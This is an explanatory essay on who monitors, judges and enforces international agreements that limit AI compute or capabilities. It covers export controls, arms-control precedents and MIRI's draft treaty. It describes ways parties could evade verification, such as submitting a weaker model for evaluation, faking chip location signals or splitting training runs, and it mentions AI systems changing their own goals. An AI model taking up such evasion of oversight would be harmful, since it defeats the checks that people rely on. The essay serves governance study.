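# Who guarantees and who judges agreements that exclude AI compute or capabilities

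## What an exclusion agreement is and which jobs keep it in force

An exclusion agreement keeps specified artificial intelligence (AI) computing power or capabilities out of use, or away from specified parties. The parties may be states or companies, and the term is descriptive, with no legal meaning of its own. Interest in such agreements comes largely from fear of an AI race. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that competition over the most capable general-purpose models could turn into an "AI arms race". It presents trusted ways of checking rivals' claims as one of the most important means of lowering that risk.

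Suppose two rival states, A and B, ban training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models) above a set size. A year later, one of A's satellites photographs a large new building in B, with heavy power lines and rows of cooling units, that is not on any list B has handed over. The building might hold chips for a forbidden run, but it might equally hold a weather service's computers, or chips that only use existing models to answer users' queries (inference). Someone has to find out what is inside, someone has to decide whether it breaks the ban, and someone has to act if it does. When A and B signed, each presumably also had some reason to think that cheating would not be worthwhile.

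These tasks amount to four jobs. An agreement that leaves one of them vacant relies on goodwill at that point.

| Job | What its holder does | In the case of the building |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects the facts, without deciding what they amount to | Photographs the site, visits it, counts chips, reads activity logs |
| Adjudicating | Makes the finding that a party has or has not broken the agreement | Decides whether the work in the building was a training run above the limit |
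| Responding | Acts on the finding | Stops chip deliveries, imposes sanctions or disables the site |
| Guaranteeing | Undertakes in advance to make the agreement hold, by supplying benefits, imposing penalties or using force | Promises A and B, before they sign, that a cheat will lose more than it gains |

Responding to a violation is different from guaranteeing an agreement. A response is a single act, and a state that retaliates because a rival cheated it may never have promised anyone anything. A guarantee is a standing promise, which the guarantor can keep by rewarding compliance, for instance with a steady supply of chips. In a year when all the parties comply, the guarantor doesn't punish anyone.

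Most of the literature uses the word "verification", which covers both monitoring and adjudicating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it as one party's ability "to attest to the actions of another party". In the case above, an inspector monitors by attesting that the building holds 10,000 chips and that they ran for thirty days, and adjudicates by attesting that B kept the agreement. An inspector could make either statement after the same visit, so a treaty that provides for "verification" without specifying which kind leaves open who judges.

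One party may hold one job or several. If A owns the satellites, controls the chip supply and has the stronger army, it may end up with all four jobs, and B would have to accept verdicts from a state that has an interest in them. A and B could instead monitor and judge each other, or set up a joint inspectorate and respond to violations themselves. Private firms can also do some of the jobs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a reporting scheme in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notification before granting access. That company would monitor by checking for the notification and respond by refusing access. The Board compares this with the duties of airlines to check passenger lists and of banks to check customers' identities to prevent money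 laundering.

### Whom an agreement binds

The ban between A and B restricts its own members, but other agreements are aimed at outsiders. If A and B agree to keep advanced chips from a third state, C, they give up only some sales. C has signed nothing, so it cannot breach the agreement. A member breaches it by failing to stop a shipment, so the monitor tracks dealers and customers more than training runs. Any action against C depends on A's and B's power over supply, because C never accepted their judgement. American export controls on chips for China also target an outsider, though one government imposes them under its own law.

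Many proposals do both at once. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's reporting scheme, developers in participating countries would have to register before using large-scale compute (computing power), and the scheme could limit access to certified developers from those countries. Excluding outsiders would then also give countries a reason to join. The Board points out that developers could avoid these rules by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

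### Counting compute

Agreements about compute need a unit. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform close to 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A thousand H100s would need about 300 days to reach that total.

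Since clusters mix chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The count depends on which measure of performance they use. Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne reported to be the most advanced of the company's chips that China can buy under licence, does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has about three-quarters more memory, which helps it run large models. It therefore counts as one H100 by arithmetic speed but as more than one by usefulness for inference.

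A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which the parties must report a training run or a chip cluster, open it to monitoring or give it up. An inspector needs different evidence to check a limit on clusters than a limit on runs. If A and B had capped clusters at 5,000 H100-equivalents, counting the chips in B's building would nearly settle whether B had complied. But they capped runs, so a count of 10,000 H100s shows only that B could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. The inspector must still establish whether B used the chips for training that month, and whether several jobs together made up one run.

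Compute attracts negotiators because of its physical properties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board begins from the fact that frontier AI cannot do without it: the amount that goes into training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The Board then argues that compute is

- detectable, because large-scale development fills clusters and data centres that are easier to watch than data or algorithms;
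- excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy and pass on data and algorithms;
- quantifiable, because an examiner can measure operations per second, memory and the links between devices;
- concentrated, because few companies can develop frontier AI and one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

All of these work better in some cases than in others. Detection works best on big sites, but monitoring large data centres gives would-be cheats a reason to spread a training run over many small ones, as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out in MIRI's *Summary* of possible verification methods. MIRI is a Berkeley group that regards frontier AI as a threat to human survival and has drafted its own treaty text. The researchers recommend tracking the chips more than the buildings, since many data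 centres train no AI and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to secure. Exclusion works on chips that have not yet left the factory. Chips already in B's building stay there unless B gives them up or someone takes them.

According to MIRI, inspectors could use present technology to start visiting data centres almost immediately, where they would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Remote methods would let B avoid these visits. A chip can exchange timed signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly where it is, but a well-equipped attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its signals. To check what the chips have been used for, MIRI suggests that data centres keep activity logs and that verifiers re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. It also suggests that verifiers compare power draw and network traffic with the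 patterns of known harmless uses.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also considers mechanisms in the chips themselves that would attest to a run's properties without revealing its contents. It finds them attractive where rivals cannot agree on a third-party auditor. Experts disagree widely about whether such mechanisms could work between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In the meantime, the Board would begin with cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting, though it adds that outside checks would still be needed.

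### Testing for a capability

Most people who want to exclude compute are trying to exclude the capabilities it produces. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, a training run of the same size yields a stronger model, so a limit that kept some ability out of reach in one year may allow it a few years later. Somebody then needs the authority to lower the limit, and whoever has that authority can make a lawful data centre unlawful by using it.

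A capability exclusion names the ability itself, for example a ban on any system that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Someone has to test for the ability, because it can't be counted or stopped at a port. The parties might honestly disagree about the test, or one might cheat. For example, B might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. To guard against this, MIRI proposes running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and can confirm that the model under test is the model in use. Present chips may not withstand attack by a determined state. Looking inside the model would not help much for now either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current interpretability techniques, which are methods for reading a system's inner workings, inadequate for verifying those workings to another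 party.

Even if those problems were solved, capabilities would be hard to judge. MIRI describes the science of evaluation as young, with capabilities in 2026 ahead of evaluators' ability to test them. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. If a model completes a simulated attack in three trials out of ten, with some help, whether it crosses the line depends on what the adjudicator thinks "can" means. Compute agreements also need judgement, as the thirty days in B's building show, but disputes about them are mostly about what happened. Under a capability agreement, the parties can accept every test result and still disagree about whether anyone has broken the rule, so it matters more who judges.

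### What exists in December 2026

The most prominent recent commitment applies to companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. The accord sets no ceiling on compute and names no capability that the companies will forgo, so it is hardly an exclusion agreement. Among the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the closest to an exclusion is a line about ensuring that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

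The accord provides for four layers of monitoring. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive their reports and see that the company fixes what they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories created no common government-appointed auditor and chose no single testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the company has kept its word to the other signatories. No one has the job of answering that broader question, and the board committee, which comes closest, belongs to the company under audit.

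Under the accord, a company that fails is responsible for its own repair. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* measures the accord against the legal standard used by CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Its writer negotiated binding agreements with companies at CFIUS, where an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the writer's view, the accord leaves others to create those conditions. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. That reading is slightly harsh, since the signatories also wrote that each company is "committed to doing this". But a commitment with no judge and no penalty depends on the reputation of whoever made it. The signatories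 allowed that codifying the steps in law "may make sense" later.

At the state level, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI, which they announced on 25 and 26 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit. A first session had already taken place, which China's commerce ministry described as part of the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's chairs and gives 27 November as the agreed date of the next session. Whether that session took place is unconfirmed. The official statements, compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Washington's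 version calls the subject "SI", while Beijing's calls it "AI".

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. None of this restricts compute or capabilities. The incident channel would be a modest form of monitoring in which each government reports on itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff.

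The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced a promise closer to an exclusion, since it would rule out a use of AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always take part in such decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the promise appears in no written statement from the talks, so an adjudicator would have no text to apply. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. They have also yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

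The United States and China have no agreement with verification in force on either AI compute or capabilities. No such agreement between other states is widely known, though a small or quiet one would be hard to rule out. Politics in both countries is against one for now. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls to slow AI development that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, did accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. An inspector could not detect either capability by counting chips.

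## The case for one power that guarantees and judges

For advanced chips, the US government already monitors, adjudicates and responds by itself. Under an agreement built around a single power, that power would also give the other parties a guarantee.

The first argument for having one power both guarantee and judge an agreement is speed. Suppose state A holds both roles, has the satellites and informants, and controls the companies that sell chips to state B. With 10,000 H100s, B could finish a forbidden training run in about a month. A can halt chip deliveries within days of suspecting a violation, because no other state has a vote. A council of states would first have to see the evidence, which A may not want to share, since an intercepted message can reveal how A intercepted it. The council would then have to agree on a finding, which any member with a veto could block. If B is attempting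 a breakout (a rush to gain the excluded capability before others can stop it), these delays give it more time to finish.

A can also enforce its own verdict. A court that can't do this has to persuade someone else to punish B, and B may bet that nobody will.

US chip controls are the nearest working example, but an imperfect one, because China never agreed to them and the US has not promised China a steady supply of chips in return for obeying them.

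### From rule to penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, normally writes the export rules. But BIS described its latest major rule, released on 16 November 2026, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that phrase highlights a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule. The rule still appeared in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS.

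BIS also decides on licence applications, which other departments can review, and it investigates. In the 2025 fiscal year its staff and partners made 1,840 checks in 73 countries on who was using exported goods and for what, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. All but 54 took place after shipment, and BIS officers at US embassies and consulates did most of the checks. They covered every kind of controlled export, not only chips, but a new international inspectorate would start with nothing comparable.

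Criminal cases go to the Department of Justice and the ordinary federal courts. Civil cases stay inside Commerce, under Part 766 of the export regulations:

1. The director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement issues a charging letter, as Bureau of Export Administration's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* (2001), from the agency's time under an earlier name, sets out.
2. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the executive branch, holds any hearing and then recommends either dismissal or a penalty. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) has the judge send that recommendation straight to the under secretary.
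3. Each side has 12 days to respond to the recommendation, then eight days to reply to the other's response.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the recommendation, the under secretary affirms, modifies or vacates it, usually on the written record alone. This is the final decision, under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review by Under Secretary*.

The official in whose name BIS issues the rules therefore also makes the department's final decision on who has broken them. The judge acts as a check on the investigators but cannot bind this official, who is their chief.

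This procedure isn't especially fast. The regulations allow a year from the charging letter to the final order, and the judge can extend that. In one older case, over a single alleged violation, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the letter in December 2007, and its *Final Decision and Order* appeared in February 2009.

BIS moves faster when it doesn't have to prove a violation. It can refuse a licence, or tell a company that a particular shipment needs one. It can put a foreign buyer on the Entity List, which cuts the buyer off from US technology unless BIS grants a licence. It can issue a temporary denial order, which the company may appeal to the administrative law judge. Most of the speed that makes a single power attractive comes from decisions like these, which officials make before any judge has heard the case.

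### What a foreign government can do about it

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the only parties to a Part 766 case are BIS and the person or company it charges. If BIS penalises a Malaysian data centre, the centre can defend itself, but Malaysia is not a party to the case. BIS can still act against the country. Commerce has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

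A foreign government's real recourse is political. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted more than 100 countries into tiers with different access to chips. Many of those countries objected, as did Nvidia and other American companies. In May the Trump administration dropped the rule in response to those complaints, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission, which had complained that the rule would reduce dozens of countries to "second-tier status", welcomed the change.

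China had a similar experience with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Beijing objected strongly, and within weeks the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend. American exporters had also lobbied against the rule, so it is hard to say how much China's objection mattered. China had also complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 about an earlier round of chip controls, and Washington replied that the organisation could not review matters of national security.

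### The controls in late 2026

The rules on direct sales to China have loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. BIS now judges each application case by case. Under conditions in the Federal Register, the seller may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that barred companies don't use the chips remotely.

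Rules on renting chips abroad have tightened. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the centre gives companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms restrictions, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

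990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 for one H100, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 per cent of full speed, that many H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold therefore applies to a cluster well before it is large enough to train a frontier model quickly. BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting a cluster between sites doesn't avoid the threshold.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Those that don't may lose access to future exports, so BIS's control over installed chips still depends on their owners wanting to buy more.

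BIS has kept its Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing, which extends US control to certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That control still applies after a manufacturer builds the chips into a foreign server. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

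BIS still relies on paperwork and visits to establish where chips are. Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to supply them as a warning sign. The National Law Review's account of the November rule includes no requirement that chips report their own location. Such reporting would be closer to the chip-level licensing in proposals for joint custody.

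The single power also interprets its own rules. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS stated that an older control on chips "for" Chinese companies had always covered chips that those companies mainly used remotely. It advised anyone who had read the control more narrowly, and so broken it, to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Yet BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. Anyone worried about breakout would welcome this power to reinterpret, because it let BIS close a gap without renegotiating a treaty. But a state subject to such rules would find it harder to know in advance what it had agreed to.

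### Two cases that test the claim of speed

On 2 October 2026 BIS announced a $2 million settlement with Lambda Research Corporation, an American maker of optical design software. The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reported that BIS alleged 66 violations between April 2021 and August 2025. Lambda's customers included Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and SiCarrier, a company in Shenzhen, both on the Entity List for part of that time. Some of the alleged violations were automatic software updates. The penalty came five and a half years after the first alleged violation. That delay might be tolerable for optical software, but it would make a penalty useless against a one-month training run.

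The US Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips. According to the Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, so control of supply worked within about a month of the request. US agents also inspected the company in June, but they did so with Singaporean police, so even a very powerful monitor worked with the host government.

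The official verdict has taken much longer. The Department of Justice took over the criminal investigation and announced no charges against Megaspeed when it described the case in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had all for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. President Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*. No foreign state could veto the listing, but concern about China's reaction may have had the same effect.

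Ordinary administration can also be slow. In 2025 thousands of licence applications sat unprocessed, and Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025) described "near paralysis" at the agency. A single power can act quickly, but whether it does depends on its own departments agreeing.

### When judging one's own case is acceptable

A guarantor that judges will often have an interest in the verdict, which violates the old legal maxim that no one should be judge in his own case. Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. He argues that impartiality is one good among several, and that designers of institutions regularly give up some of it to get more of the others. Anyone who objects to self-judging must show that the conflict of interest is avoidable and that avoiding it is worth giving up some of those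 other goods.

Vermeule's main examples include American agencies, many of which make rules, investigate, prosecute and adjudicate. Federal law generally separates prosecutors from judges at the lower levels of an agency but exempts the people at the top, much as the Commerce procedure does. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a state medical board that investigated doctors and then judged them. Vermeule writes only about constitutions and public law, so each of his reasons needs testing before anyone applies it to states.

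Vermeule's most basic reason is that self-judging is sometimes unavoidable. Unless appeals go on for ever, somebody makes the final ruling, including on the limits of their own power. A nominally neutral body may not help, because interested parties appoint it. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts. The argument applies well to an international inspectorate, since states would choose its members, pay for it, and could try to remove its head. But it equally supports making B the judge, or having A and B judge each other. Vermeule says the choice in such cases has to rest on other grounds.

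Expertise is a better reason to choose A. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn about it, so excluding them may leave the decision to someone who knows less. The problem is worse between states than in a courtroom, because A's best evidence may be secret and a neutral judge might never see it. However, secrecy also prevents B from answering that evidence. Knowing more makes A a better monitor, but it makes A a better judge only if A reports honestly what it knows.

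Vermeule's argument from cost is weaker between states. He points out that local tennis tournaments pay for referees only in the last rounds and let the players call the lines before that. But an arbitration panel costs very little compared with a frontier data centre. The main drawback of a panel is delay, especially where B could finish a forbidden run before the panel meets.

Delay also matters in Vermeule's argument about "energy", by which he means an institution's readiness to act. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though a president might pardon his own accomplices, because a legislature would be too slow to calm a rebellion. "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal," Hamilton wrote. A state that fears B's next model will watch B more closely than a neutral official would and be readier to act. Of Vermeule's reasons, this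 one probably applies most strongly to AI agreements, though the Megaspeed case shows that a powerful state's other interests can also make it less ready to act.

Vermeule's argument from independence hardly applies to a guarantor. Members of Congress set their own pay because the framers feared that anyone else who set it would control them. Judging their own case protects them from domination by another institution. A strong guarantor like A needs no such protection from B, and the argument would more naturally support giving B a say in its own case. A can still refuse to guarantee anything unless it makes the final ruling, but that is bargaining power, which Vermeule's argument doesn't justify.

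Vermeule also relies on substitutes for impartiality. A president who abuses the pardon power can be impeached. Expelling a member of the House or Senate takes a two-thirds vote of that chamber, which makes it harder for a bare majority to purge its opponents. Nothing equivalent constrains A in its dealings with B. Congress, the courts and the chip companies all restrain BIS to some degree, but none of them answers to China. The parties would have to write substitutes into the agreement, such as a duty on A to publish its reasons, or a right for B to withdraw if A cuts off supply without showing a breach. Each of these would make A somewhat slower to act.

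### What the arrangement needs in order to work

A single guarantor needs a lasting lead in chip supply. Much of the American lead depends on TSMC's factories abroad, and Washington controls the chips made there only while foreign manufacturers depend on American technology and accept American rules. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires chip designers headquartered in Israel to get individual approval before a factory can ship certain advanced chips of their design without a licence. Added requirements like these give third countries more reason to look for another supplier.

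The excluded party must also gain more by complying than by making its own chips. In simplified form, B complies if

chance that supply continues × value of the supplied chips > value of home-made chips − cost of developing them

Larger or better supplies raise the left side, and the H200 licences could be a step in that direction. But A's freedom to judge quickly and alone lowers B's estimate of the chance that supply will continue. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington published one major chip rule and never enforced it, introduced and suspended another, relaxed limits on sales to China, and then restricted remote access. Even if each decision was sensible, a buyer planning a data centre for the next ten years would have trouble relying on the next decision. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American lobby group, warned Trump in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would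 lead other countries to remove "American nodes" from their supply chains. Its members want to sell abroad, so they have reason to exaggerate, but their customers do have the incentive they describe.

B can also buy A's chips while it develops its own, unless the agreement forbids this and A can detect it. The supplied chips then help B through the years when its own are worse. Once B has paid for its factories, the cost of developing them is no longer a reason not to make its own chips, and A cannot regain its leverage simply by becoming a more reliable supplier.

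## The case for rivals judging each other

A state that makes its own chips, or expects to, has little reason to accept a supplier's verdicts. If A and B are both great powers, each can instead monitor the other and decide for itself whether the other has cheated and what to do about it, though the two may never agree.

Supporters of this arrangement argue that great powers judge their rivals for themselves anyway. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon is unlikely to wait for a court, or to accept a ruling that it has nothing to fear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, expect in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that both the United States and China will insist on verification "founded on their own analysis". They concede that no agreement can stop a party from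 protecting itself as it sees fit.

In such an agreement, the two rivals guarantee the limit themselves. Each stays within it because the other would otherwise abandon it too. Neither relies on anyone else's army or budget. But the threat to abandon the limit only deters a breach if the side that discovers it could still catch up.

### How the INF Treaty and New START worked

Washington and Moscow controlled nuclear weapons in this way for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Each side monitored the other by "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing, and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. Inspectors also visited bases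 and permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country.

Complaints went to the Special Verification Commission, made up of representatives of the two governments. The representatives could agree on a clarification or a new procedure, but the commission could not rule on who was right.

New START, which came into force in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Each government could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Each also notified the other when it moved its weapons, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have* (2026).

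New START's joint commission couldn't impose a ruling either. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that it had. The two governments argued about this for years but kept observing the treaty's limits. About a hundred launchers were in dispute, too few to affect either side's ability to retaliate.

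Rivals can also narrow a dispute by measuring together. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit. Estimates from seismic signals were uncertain, so in 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a case of rivals developing verification methods together. The two governments then agreed on new monitoring rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990, though nobody ever ruled on the earlier accusations.

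### How the two treaties ended

INF inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at a range the treaty banned. Russia replied that the missile flew less than 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles, and complained about American target missiles and armed drones. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 but resolved none of these disputes.

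In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister at an exhibition park outside Moscow. American officials stayed away, since a canister doesn't show how far the missile can fly. The United States gave six months' notice in February and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using the type of launcher Russia had complained about. Russia had declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but dropped the moratorium in 2025.

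The American accusation was probably correct. NATO governments endorsed it, and the Dutch said their own intelligence confirmed it. But Russia never had to answer to anyone except its accuser, and governments outside the two camps had no ruling to rely on.

Monitoring under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its full-scale war in Ukraine. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped the required data exchanges, although both governments said they still respected the numerical limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) recounted. The United States responded by withholding its own data, which was proportionate but left both sides with less information for judging each other.

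The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Trump made no formal response, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, instead said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense while China was building up its arsenal. Washington may have cared less about the alleged violations than about getting a different treaty. When the country alleging a breach also judges it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the finding is genuine or an excuse.

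In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media report *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, a principle that contains nothing for inspectors to check.

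Reciprocity may work less well for AI than it did for warheads. The United States and Russia hold about 4,000 warheads each, so either could discover a violation and spend years responding without losing the ability to retaliate. A secret training run could leave much less time to respond, particularly if the resulting model sped up work on the next one. A can tolerate a dispute as slow as the one over the 9M729 missile if a breach brings only a modest lead, but it needs a way to stop the run itself if a breach could be decisive.

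### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues think a breach could be decisive. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction, and they propose a halt that could last for decades. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

Their limits on training are strict. The running times below assume, as before, that each H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and runs at 40 per cent of that.

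| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days | Up to 42 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | 18 days to 5 years | 42 minutes to 3 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years | More than 3 days |

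The draft's main ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. The drafters set the limit this low because the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research into better algorithms. A separate ban, starting at 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model.

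Article IV requires explicit approval for the middle band, but the commentary describes the same band as needing "reporting but not approval". If the article prevails, either power can refuse to let the other's training run begin.

Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each member would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to inspect and, as Scher and colleagues say openly, easier to strike.

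An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and make all proactive decisions by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the thresholds. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either country could veto any decision the technical body made.

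The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, based on their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries all the information it received, unfiltered. It would depend heavily on intelligence from members' spies and satellites, because the drafters consider it unprecedented to give an international body an adequate intelligence service of its own.

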